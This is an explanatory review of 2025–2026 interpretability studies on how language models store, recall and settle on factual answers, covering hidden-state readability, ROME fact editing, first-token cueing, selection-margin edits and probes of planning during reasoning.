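*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) identifies an answer in a hidden state without converting the state into tokens. The study used 2,256 factual questions with 62 recurring answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports. Rana took a model's answer from its written reply, which had to name exactly one of the 62. For each answer and layer, Rana then averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompts that the model had answered that way, correctly or not. An answer was readable in a new question if that question's hidden state was closer to the average for the model's own answer than to the average for any other answer of the same kind.

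In all four models, the share of questions with a readable answer jumped at a single layer:

| Model | Layer of the jump | Readable one layer earlier | Readable at the jump | Wrong answers corrected by moving the state late in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% | 83% |

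A classifier given only the spelling of the question identified the model's answer 11% to 18% of the time, so name cues explain at most a small part of this. Rana also removed from the states every direction the model uses to write any token of the 62 names. After this, readability late in the network was still 94% in Llama 3.1 8B, so the averages capture more than the first token's output score.

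The last column comes from a test of whether the model uses this information. Rana took questions that a model had answered incorrectly and, at one layer, added to its state the average state for the right answer minus the average for the wrong one. The model then wrote its reply as usual. At 90% of the way through the network, this corrected most of the errors, while random changes of the same size gave the right answer in 2% to 4% of cases. At the depths tested before the jump, changing the state corrected at most 1% of the errors.

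The size of the change alone does not explain the early failures. In Llama 3.2 1B, moving the state by 17% of its usual length corrected 36% of the errors at the jump, but even moving it by 44% before the jump corrected no more than 4%. Rana points out that the large changes near the output could write the answer into the state directly, so the success rates there are weaker evidence of how the model recalls facts.

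This test uses the written answer, which makes it stronger than one that only measures a change in a token's probability. But it works only for answers shared by several questions, since each average needs at least five questions about three or more subjects. The jump was also much smaller for sports, at 7 to 19 percentage points, than for the other three kinds of answer, at 41 to 52.

The layer at which an answer appears depends on how researchers look for it, so it isn't simply the layer where the model recalls a fact. Rana found the jump at layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Gupta and colleagues, using the tuned lens, found one-token answers near layer 20 in the closely related Llama3-8B. The two studies also used different questions and prompts.

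### When an edit counts as a success

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing facts in the model. Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix W in an MLP as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. The key is the pattern that the subject's last token produces in that MLP. The researchers search for a value that makes the model give the new answer, and then store the pair with a small change to the matrix:

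W_new = W + Λ × (C⁻¹ × k)ᵀ

C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps limit damage to other memories. The vector Λ is set so that W_new × k equals v. Edits carried over best to other wordings when they were made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, which matched the tracing results. But as Geva and colleagues note, Hase and others later showed that edits can also change a fact in places where tracing does not locate it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

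On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new, false answer becomes more probable than the true one, even if the model would write something else. An edit would pass if the new answer had a probability of 2%, the true one 1% and some third answer 60%. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the records.

Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities, which gives an upper limit on how often a model would give the new answer if it sampled its replies. The two probabilities can't total more than 100%, so the average probability of the new answer is at most (100 + average difference) / 2. The table applies this limit to reworded prompts, which show whether the edit extends beyond the original sentence. MEND and KE are earlier editing methods. All figures except the average difference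 are percentages.

| Method | Success, original prompt | Success, reworded prompt | Average difference, reworded prompt (points) | Most that sampled replies could succeed, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 62.7 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 46.6 | 73.3 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 14.6 | 57.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 12.2 | 56.1 |

If testers sampled the answers, success rates on reworded prompts would therefore fall for all four methods, by at least 9 points for MEND and 15 for ROME. Greedy decoding could give different results. On the original prompt, ROME's average difference was 97.9 points, so the model would nearly always begin with the new answer.

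The paper's measurements of longer text also show a weaker effect than the success rates. The researchers had the edited models write about each subject and compared the wording with Wikipedia articles about things that have the new property. The similarity score was 31.9 without an edit, 41.9 with ROME and 31.2 with KE, so KE's edits brought the text no closer to the new fact. In one example, they edited the model to place Liberty Island in Scotland. After a MEND edit, the model still described the island's surroundings as the Statue of Liberty and Ellis Island, while after a ROME edit it mentioned Loch Lomond.

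Fifteen volunteers compared texts on 50 facts and were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact as they were to choose text from a restricted form of fine-tuning. Neither this comparison nor the similarity score measures whether a complete answer is correct, so they can't be converted into a success rate. Writing about an island's surroundings also requires the model to draw conclusions from the edited fact, which is harder than repeating it.

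### Which facts these studies trace

The facts in this research have unusually common answers. CounterFact has 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects but only 749 different answers, so each answer appears about 29 times on average. The older models also produce few correct long answers. For GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues had 1,385 prompts with one-token answers, but only 98 prompts for the first token of three-token answers.

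PRISM's exact-recall group is the best evidence for recall in the middle MLPs, but it is even narrower, because PRISM used a subject's popularity to judge whether the model had memorized the fact. A country's name is the answer to thousands of questions in the training data, and a model may learn to retrieve it the same way for many of them, as Rana's averages suggest. The full name of a little-known person may be the answer to only one or two. The model would have to retrieve that name without a shared method and then get every token right, so it may not use the mechanism that was located with countries and cities.

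## Experiments that supply the correct first token

Researchers can test how much of an answer depends on its first token by supplying that token and letting the model write the rest. Yeom and colleagues measured how probable the correct first token is when a model gets no help. Two other experiments from 2026 supplied the correct first token and then checked the complete answer. In both, this corrected many wrong answers, but most stayed wrong.

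### First-Token Cueing

Sok and colleagues modeled their method, First-Token Cueing, on a technique from psychology in which people with a word on the tip of their tongue hear how it begins. They first ask a model a question, with five solved examples and an instruction to give only the answer. They then ask again, but prefill the reply with the first token of the correct answer. The model uses greedy decoding both times, and another language model grades the complete replies.

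They tested 16 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The English questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, another set of real search questions. The main results cover only gold answers of two or more tokens, which are the large majority, because the cue reveals the whole answer when it is a single token.

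| Model | Accuracy without cue | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Accuracy with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6% | 22% | 37% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15% | 32% | 19% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 49% | 8% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 46% | 6% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 45% | 5% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 45% | 5% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 47% | 4% | 84% |

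The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% in all but the three least accurate models. The cue also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, perhaps because the model had been about to use a different accepted wording, but every model gained more than three correct answers for each one it lost.

The cue worked best when the model already ranked the gold token near the top. On average, the cue corrected 65.5% of errors where the gold token ranked second to fifth, but only 30.3% of those where the token ranked below 1,000th.

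Sok and colleagues also supplied longer openings of the gold answer, adding one token at a time. One token was enough to correct 47% of Llama 3.1 70B's errors, and about a third needed more. The remaining 19% stayed wrong even when the model received the entire gold answer. This can happen only if the model adds something that changes the answer or the grader rejects a good reply, and both happened elsewhere in the study. For example, Llama 3.1 8B extended the one-token answer "Colorado" to "Colorado River".

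To check the grader, one of the researchers labelled 200 replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The grader had wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 13, including "1776" where the gold answer was July 4, 1776. Nine of the 13 were cued replies, so the measured benefit of the cue is probably a little too small.

### Smaller gains in other languages

MKQA contains NQ-Open questions in 26 languages, and the researchers tested seven of them. The cue raised accuracy in all seven, but the gains varied widely. These are the gains in percentage points for three of the models:

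| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.8 | 20.1 | 18.3 |
| Spanish | 26.7 | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| Japanese | 19.5 | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| Korean | 18.8 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| Chinese | 18.2 | 9.9 | 11.0 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Russian | 15.7 | 6.6 | 3.7 |

One reason is that a token covers less of the answer in some languages. Qwen's tokenizer splits the average Russian answer into 6.5 tokens, and the first has only 1.25 characters. In English, the average answer has 4.3 tokens and the first has 2.6 characters. Llama's tokenizer produces longer first tokens in Russian, and the Llama models gain more from being given the correct first token in that language.

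Korean first tokens have even fewer characters than Russian ones under Qwen's tokenizer, yet supplying them produces a larger gain, so length is only part of the explanation. A Korean character narrows down the answer more than a Russian letter does because it represents a whole syllable.

### Random, wrong and generic openings

A cue might help just by changing how the reply starts. To test this, Sok and colleagues replaced the gold token with one drawn at random from the vocabulary. All 16 models got worse, by 22.7 points on average.

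They also tried supplying a plausible wrong first token, the model's most probable token other than the gold token. This lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, while the gold token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions, so the gain requires more than a plausible first token.

But many of the tokens treated as wrong must have been acceptable. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 38.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly after such a token under strict matching, which requires a reply to be identical to a listed answer apart from details such as capitals and articles. A reply can pass that test only if its first token can begin an accepted answer. Tokens that begin only wrong answers would probably have lowered accuracy further.

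A generic opening made almost no difference. Sok and colleagues adapted "Given the question, my answer is: " from multiple-choice tests by Cappelletti and colleagues. It changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by less than a point on each English set, whereas supplying the correct first token added 13 to 21 points. The models' prompts already included an instruction to answer directly and five examples of direct answers, so a generic opening could add little.

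### What the cue gives away

None of these controls rules out guessing. If a question asks for the host city of the 1900 Olympics and the reply begins with "P", a model could guess "Paris" without knowing the fact. Longer cues reveal more of the answer, and they helped more. In Qwen2.5 72B, strict accuracy rose by 8.1 points with single-character cues and by 16.6 points with cues of four or more characters.

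The objection is strongest for errors where none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the gold answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cue still corrected 40% of these errors. Sok and colleagues also tried letting the model complete its answer from each of its own likely first tokens instead, counting an error as corrected if any completion was right. That corrected only 25%.

The cue's advantage over the model's own openings was about 8 points when only one answer in the data set began with the cued token, 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers did, and close to zero when more than 20 did. If the cue helped only by giving the answer away, its advantage should have been greatest when only one answer began with that token.

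This is only moderate evidence against guessing, because a token that begins ten answers in the data set may still begin only one plausible answer to a particular question. For instance, few Olympic host cities begin with "P".

### The crossed-cue test

A stronger test compares the correct first token with an incorrect one that is about as informative. Sok and colleagues paired questions from the same data set whose answers had the same broad type, such as a person or a place. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's candidates. They ran each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's.

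For example, a model asked for an Olympic host city might receive "P" for Paris or "L" for London. If the letter only narrows the options, either one should lead equally well to a confident answer.

Each token is correct for one question and incorrect for the other, so pairing cancels out the effect of tokens that are easy to continue after any question. "Leon", for example, tends to lead to "Leonardo". The researchers also matched the two tokens by the probability the model assigned them before the cue. In the main results, one was at most about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

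They then measured the average entropy of the model's continuation, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence:

| Model | Questions | Answer changed after correct opening | Answer changed after incorrect opening | More confident after correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,332 | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,485 | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,845 | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
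| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models changed their original answers about as often after an incorrect opening as after a correct one, so a changed answer is not evidence that the model recognized the correct opening. The model's confidence in its continuation is more informative, because it was higher after the correct opening in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

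This shows that the models often have some information linking the question to the right answer, beyond the answer's broad type. But that information may not include the fact itself. A model that has only the information that a novelist was French might continue the start of a French name more confidently than the start of an English one. Matching the openings by probability should reduce this effect, but may not remove it. In a third or more of the cases, the incorrect opening led to the more confident continuation.

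Sok and colleagues use the term "first-token recall failures" for errors that are corrected by supplying the correct first token, partly because reasoning sampled from the models themselves also corrects most of them. However, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) excludes reasoning from its test of encoding because a model can infer a fact it has not stored.

### Finding the right opening without help

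If a model is more confident after a correct opening, it might find that opening by trying many. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting with the most probable token for each letter from A to Z and each digit from 0 to 9. They then selected the answer with the highest total probability.

The search raised strict accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. Beam search, a standard method that tracks several partial answers at once, reached 53.0%. But at least one of the 36 candidates was correct for 64.2% of the questions, so the search usually produced a correct answer but often failed to select it.

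The model tends to be more confident when continuing from its own opening, which explains much of this. On questions where its original answer began with the wrong character, the right character led to a more confident continuation than the typical alternative 82.7% of the time, but it beat the model's own wrong character only 39.9% of the time. Distinguishing a correct opening from a matched incorrect one is therefore of little practical use without the gold answer or some outside source.

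### Reading a token and selecting it

First-Token Cueing examines only the model's inputs and outputs. In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined the internal layers too. They distinguished between a token being readable in the middle layers and the model writing it, which happens only if the token also scores highest at the output.

The experiments used 500 questions from PopQA and eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, six of them base models. A question counted as a failure if the gold token was not the model's most probable token at the start of the answer, ignoring tokens without letters or digits. Each model failed on 358 to 426 questions.

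They counted the gold token as readable if its scores in the middle and upper layers beat those of all the comparison tokens, which came from other answers of the same kind. The logit lens found it readable in 23% to 42% of failures, a version of the tuned lens in 33% to 43%, and a trained probe in 27% to 31%. A probe trained on random labels found it readable in 10% to 15%, so some of the readable cases are probably due to chance. All three methods agreed that it was readable in only 10% to 16% of failures.

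Ruscio and Thompson later corrected their paper because their software had applied the model's final rescaling step twice. With this error, the reconstructed top token for Qwen2.5 3B matched the model's actual top token only 16% of the time. The correction raised this to 98% and led them to withdraw a claim that different models fail for different reasons. All of their results given here are the corrected ones.

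### The selection margin

At the output, the gold token a competes with the token b that the model selects instead. The selection margin is the difference between their logits:

margin = |w_a| × s_a − |w_b| × s_b

Here w_a is the vector the model uses to score token a, and |w_a| is its length. The support s_a = u_a · h measures how far the final hidden state h extends in the direction of w_a, where u_a is w_a scaled to length 1. A negative margin means the wrong token scores higher than the correct one.

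The edit raises the support for the gold token to a target T, the median support in cases where the same model answered correctly:

h_new = h + (T − s_a) × u_a

Suppose both vectors have length 1, the gold token has support 5, the wrong token has support 7, and T is 8. The margin is then −2. The edit adds 3 units in the gold token's direction, which raises its support to 8. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.2, the wrong token also rises by 0.6, so the new margin is 8 − 7.6 = 0.4 and the model selects the gold token. If the wrong token had started with support 8, it would have risen to 8.6, and the model would still have selected it.

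The edit made the gold token the top prediction in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for random changes of the same size. In nearly all the remaining failures, the original wrong token was still the top prediction, as in the last example. The edit was less effective in the five Qwen3 base models that Ruscio and Thompson added, succeeding in 47.0% of failures in the smallest and 85.4% in the largest.

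These success rates provide little evidence about the models' factual knowledge, because the software uses the gold answer to select which token to raise. With a high enough target, the same edit could make a model begin its answer with almost any token.

The margin also reflects a bias toward common tokens. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final hidden states over all the questions, which removes most of what is specific to any one fact. This average state favored the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures and tended to give more frequent tokens higher logits. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected the first token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, so this bias alone rarely causes the failure.

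Support for the gold token can also depend on the prompt's format. Each model answered 18 to 45 questions correctly in one format but not in another. Copying the hidden state from the successful prompt to the failing one, three-quarters of the way through the network, corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of these cases. Copying a hidden state from a different question did so in at most 12%. So by that depth, the hidden state already carried information specific to the fact.

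### Readable failures are not easier to repair

The edit corrected failures less often when the logit lens could read the answer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model had almost written those answers. Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit produced the right first token in 75.2% of the readable failures and 91.5% of the unreadable ones. The difference had the same sign in all eight models and was statistically significant in five.

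Part of this difference probably comes from the edit. Readable failures were already closer to the target level of support, so the edit gave them a smaller push, although they had about the same gap to close. The result is good evidence that readability does not make failures easier to repair, but weak evidence that it makes them harder.

The software also matched these records by question text, which can mix up repeated questions. Ruscio and Thompson call the comparison provisional. The Qwen3 tests avoided this problem and gave differences of 8 to 31 points in the same direction.

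*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a related mismatch. It tested 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector to the model's hidden states to make it perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In ten combinations, the vector worked although the logit lens could not recover the correct answers at any layer. The logit lens recovered the answers but the vector failed in only three. So a logit lens failure does not prove that an intervention will fail.

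### From the first token to the full answer

Ruscio and Thompson then applied the edit while the models wrote their answers. They changed only the first step and let each model continue on its own:

| Model | Failures with the right first token after the edit | Failures with a correct full answer after the edit | Most that correct openings could lead to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 38.0% | 45% |
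| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.7% | 30.5% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.8% | 33.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 92.5% | 35.1% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.5% | 34.2% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 89.9% | 31.2% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8% | 33.0% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.0% | 33.9% | 39% |

The last column divides the share of correct answers by the share of correct first tokens. Because some correct answers used an alias that begins with another token, this ratio is an upper limit on how often replies that began with the gold token were correct. At least 55% of those replies were therefore wrong. Scoring only the first token would have given a success rate more than twice as high as scoring complete answers.

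Prefix ambiguity may account for some of the difference, since the gold token sometimes also begins another answer of the same kind.

A second edit, which also adjusted the wrong token's support, raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct first tokens from 84.6% to 90.5%, but the share of correct full answers fell slightly, from 38.0% to 36.9%.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Whenever the edit succeeds, the model continues just as it would after a prefilled gold token. This is because the edit acts after the last layer, on a hidden state that the model does not use again, so it can affect later tokens only by changing the first token.

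The differences in the results must therefore come mainly from the questions, the models and how the researchers counted errors. PopQA is a harder test. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced it, describes existing sets such as Natural Questions as often dominated by popular subjects. PopQA draws facts of 16 kinds at random from Wikidata, including many about obscure subjects. A model is less likely to have stored facts about obscure subjects, and a correct first token can't supply a fact the model hasn't stored.

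Ruscio and Thompson set no minimum answer length, which favors the edit. When an answer is one token long, the edit supplies all of it. Some PopQA answers are a single word, and *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) gives the example of George Rankin's occupation, "Politician". Sok and colleagues excluded one-token answers.

The two teams also started from different sets of errors. Sok and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it was wrong as a whole, so their set included some cases where the model had already chosen the gold token and the cue could add nothing. Ruscio and Thompson judged failure by the first token alone, so they left out answers that began correctly and then went wrong, but included correct answers that were worded differently. Based on their counts, 2% to 5% of these failures were correct answers before any edit.

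Their overall accuracy of 13.8% to 28.0% covers all 500 questions, while the 30.5% to 38.0% covers only the failures, so the first range is not a baseline for the second either.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 360 of the 500 PopQA questions wrongly. After the edit, 136 of its 358 failures had correct answers, but up to 16 of those had been correct before. The edit therefore corrected roughly 33% to 38% of the wrong answers (120 to 136 of 360), whereas First-Token Cueing corrected 46% of the instruction-tuned version's errors. Part of the gap arises because prefilling always supplies the gold token, while the edit sometimes failed to produce it. The grading also differed, since Ruscio and Thompson searched the reply for a listed alias and Sok and colleagues used a language model.

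On these figures, the first token decides the outcome for roughly a third to a half of this model's errors. In the other cases, the model needs to be given more of the answer, may not know the fact, or gave an answer that was graded incorrectly.

Both experiments also used prompts that make the model begin its reply with the answer. The first token can matter much less when a reply begins with reasoning, as *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* found for instruction-tuned models on school mathematics problems.

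## Answers settled before they are written

Many replies begin with words that are not part of the answer. In "an elephant", the first token is an article, but it rules out "a whale". If a model's choice of "an" depends on the noun, the model must have some information about the answer before writing any of it. When a model reasons in writing, hundreds of words may come before the answer, and researchers have tried to find out how early in that text the answer stops changing.

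### Rhymes planned a line ahead

The best-known example comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found components of the hidden state that corresponded to "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed these components, the model chose other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

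The change in the earlier words suggests that the model did not simply look for a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the Plan?* (2026) that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, so other researchers cannot reproduce it. Maar and colleagues designed a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

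Their method, called steering, adds the difference between two average hidden states, much as Rana did to correct wrong answers. Here each average came from the ends of lines that shared a rhyme, such as "light" for one and "sing" for the other. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single position in one layer. Before steering, Gemma 2 9B completed a couplet about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

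To check whether the earlier words in the second line prepare for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply that word again. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though the remaining text didn't require a rhyme. When the line had been written under steering, the models chose the new rhyme at similar rates.

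The models' hidden states seem to encode the sound of a line's ending more than a particular word. Steering between the rhyming words "night" and "light" changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. A hidden state can therefore contain information about how a line will end before the exact word is determined.

### Articles and verbs that depend on the answer

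Maar and colleagues used the same method on questions whose answers take "a" or "an". They grouped 20 nouns into ten pairs, such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered each pair in both directions. Two solved examples in the prompt showed the model how to answer, with an article and a noun. For each noun, they computed the steering vector from 13 questions and tested it on five others. They also tested seven questions per pair that either noun could answer.

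They tried steering at the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it, and kept the position and layer with the largest effect. The best position was usually the last word.

Steering towards a noun made its article more common in all 23 models, and also made the noun itself more common. But when the question clearly pointed to the other noun in the pair, steering produced the target noun far less often than questions that pointed to the target did.

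The paper reports articles and nouns separately, so it does not show how often both changed in the same reply. A model steered from "an elephant" towards "a whale" might write "a" and then a third noun, which would count as a success for the article and a failure for the noun. The steering vector also comes from questions whose answers differ in both article and noun, so it may directly make "a" more likely, whichever noun follows.

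A smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B shows that a verb and the number after it can change separately. The questions were simple subtractions, such as how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost. Each answer began "Now there", so the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number, which was always 1 or 3. When the correct answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb in 52.8% of replies but never changed the number. When the correct answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of replies and the number in 9.0%.

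The second direction is better evidence that the model had prepared its answer in advance. On the question about keys, steering led the model to write "is" in 93% of replies and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the change of verb can't explain the change of number. But each direction had only ten test questions, so this question alone could account for most of the 9.4%.

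These results show that a token before the answer can carry information about it, although all a tester can infer from "an" alone is that the next word begins with a vowel sound.

### The moment a preference stops changing

Zhang and colleagues tested when an answer settles during written reasoning by giving a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, arithmetic problems with a fixed layout. In the main task, the model had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. It wrote the sum of the first two, the sum of the other two, the total, and the word "even" or "odd". On the last line it wrote "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

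One might look for an early decision by stopping the model partway and letting it finish from there. With greedy decoding this reveals nothing, because the model always writes the same ending, so the answer would seem settled from the first word. Zhang and colleagues instead computed the probability of each complete verdict at every step and took the difference of the logarithms:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

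When δ is 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "no", which corresponds to 88% against 12% if those are the only options. They then defined three quantities:

- **Onset** is the first token at which software can read the verdict from the reply.
- **Commitment time** is the earliest step before onset at which the model favors its eventual answer by a δ of at least 2 in size, provided that the favored answer does not change again before onset.
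- **Lead** is the number of tokens between commitment time and onset.

If the verdict appears at token 43 and the preference for it settled at token 26, the lead is 17 tokens. The averages were as follows, with the last column from a second run that controlled the format of the replies more strictly:

| Task | Onset (token) | Lead (tokens) | Lead in the stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
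| Same task, different wording | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The long average leads for the first three tasks come from a minority of replies, since the median leads were only 9 or 10 tokens. The layout also explains part of the lead, because the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict and so has already given the answer in another form. The leads of 3.5 to 4.7 tokens in the stricter run are roughly the distance from that word to the verdict.

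In the original even-or-odd task, the favored answer switched about four times on average before it settled. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that declares the answer settled once δ reaches 2 in either direction and the same answer has led for three steps. The rule declared an answer settled almost at the beginning of each reply and predicted the eventual verdict only 52% of the time, about as well as guessing. In the stricter run, rules tuned to each task predicted 90% to 100% of verdicts, but only once the reply was at least a third complete, or about two-thirds complete in the even-or-odd tasks.

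The simple rule did much better on the comparison of two sums, where it was right 95% of the time. In that task, the preference settled after only about five tokens of the reply, on average. The comparison probably settles so much earlier than the even-or-odd answer because a rough sense of size is often enough to tell which sum is larger, while one wrong digit can change whether a total is even.

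An early and stable preference indicates which answer the model will give, but not whether that answer is correct. Qwen3-4B got 10 of the 64 comparison problems wrong, and in 8 of them it had settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before writing it. The lead for correct answers was 32.9 tokens, but eight cases are too few to show that wrong answers generally settle later.

These are also arithmetic problems, not tests of recall. The question contains everything the model needs, and only two answers are possible. In the middle of a sum, the model is about to write a digit, so both verdicts are very unlikely. δ shows only which verdict would be more likely if the model had to give one immediately.

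Steering did not reliably change the answers. At the highest strength Zhang and colleagues tested, it moved δ, their measure of the model's preference between the two answers, in the intended direction in 68% of cases. The average shift was only 0.115, compared with a typical gap of about 2.6 between the answers. The favored answer switched in 1.6% of cases, and no written verdict changed.

### How far ahead hidden states reach

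In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that models plan their reasoning in advance. They trained a probe to take the hidden state at any point in a model's reasoning and predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens, or the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks to test Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained to reason.

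In one task, the model had to count how often a digit appeared in a list and decide whether the count was odd or even. For the smaller model, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing, just before the model counted the last digit, and 0.97 just after. In Qwen3-32B, the probability rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point.

A probe can miss information in a hidden state. But both models also did little better than chance on this task when they had to answer without reasoning, so there was probably little for the probe to find.

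On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the final answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the models gave when told to skip the reasoning, and on most tasks the models were more accurate still when they reasoned in full. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early states contain a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a finished plan.

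That rough impression can still be used to decide when to skip reasoning. When the probe was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers had Qwen3-32B stop reasoning and answer directly. This happened on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the counting problems. Across all 12 tasks, it happened on 2.8% of questions and lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, a net loss of about one correct answer for every hundred such questions.

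The reasoning itself was much harder to predict. In the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead. Early states also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except on tasks where a longer question requires more steps.

An answer can be predictable even if the path to it is not, because many paths may lead to the same answer. Suppose a model could begin its reasoning in ten equally likely ways, and all ten end in "yes". Its next token is hard to predict, but its answer is certain. By contrast, when a model counts digits, the wording is fairly predictable because each line follows the same pattern, but the answer stays open until the last digit.

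Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Early preferences were reliable for comparing two sums but useless for predicting whether a total would be even. The two studies therefore agree more than the phrases "commitment before the answer" and "short foresight" might suggest.

How far ahead a model prepares can also depend on the task it has learned. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on an artificial grammar and on finding a path through a network of points. They compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes, then measured the mutual information between the code for everything the model computed before its first output token and the codes for its final-layer states at later tokens. Mutual information is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another.

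In the grammar task, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, it did not fall steadily, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the destination.

Each network also contained two correct paths and one wrong one. When the model found one correct path, its early computation shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the wrong one on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long paths. A model's computation can therefore contain information about an answer that the model doesn't write, as Yan and Jia also found when models listed several cities or songs. These small models show that ordinary next-token training can teach a model to look further ahead when a task needs it, but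 they don't show that large chat models do so when they answer factual questions.

None of this work shows when a model settles on a long name. The answers in these reasoning studies are mostly a single word, letter or number, and Xu and colleagues' probe works only if one token identifies the answer. A model might settle early on which person it will name and still get the surname wrong.

### Predicting errors 48 tokens into the reasoning

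A hidden state might also show whether an answer will be correct without showing what the answer is. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for every token. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles that gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

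Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. The test covered 412 replies, 45 of them wrong.

Much of this result may come from the probe detecting which questions are hard. In a second test on 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin compared the probe with a baseline that combined token probabilities with simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero improvement.

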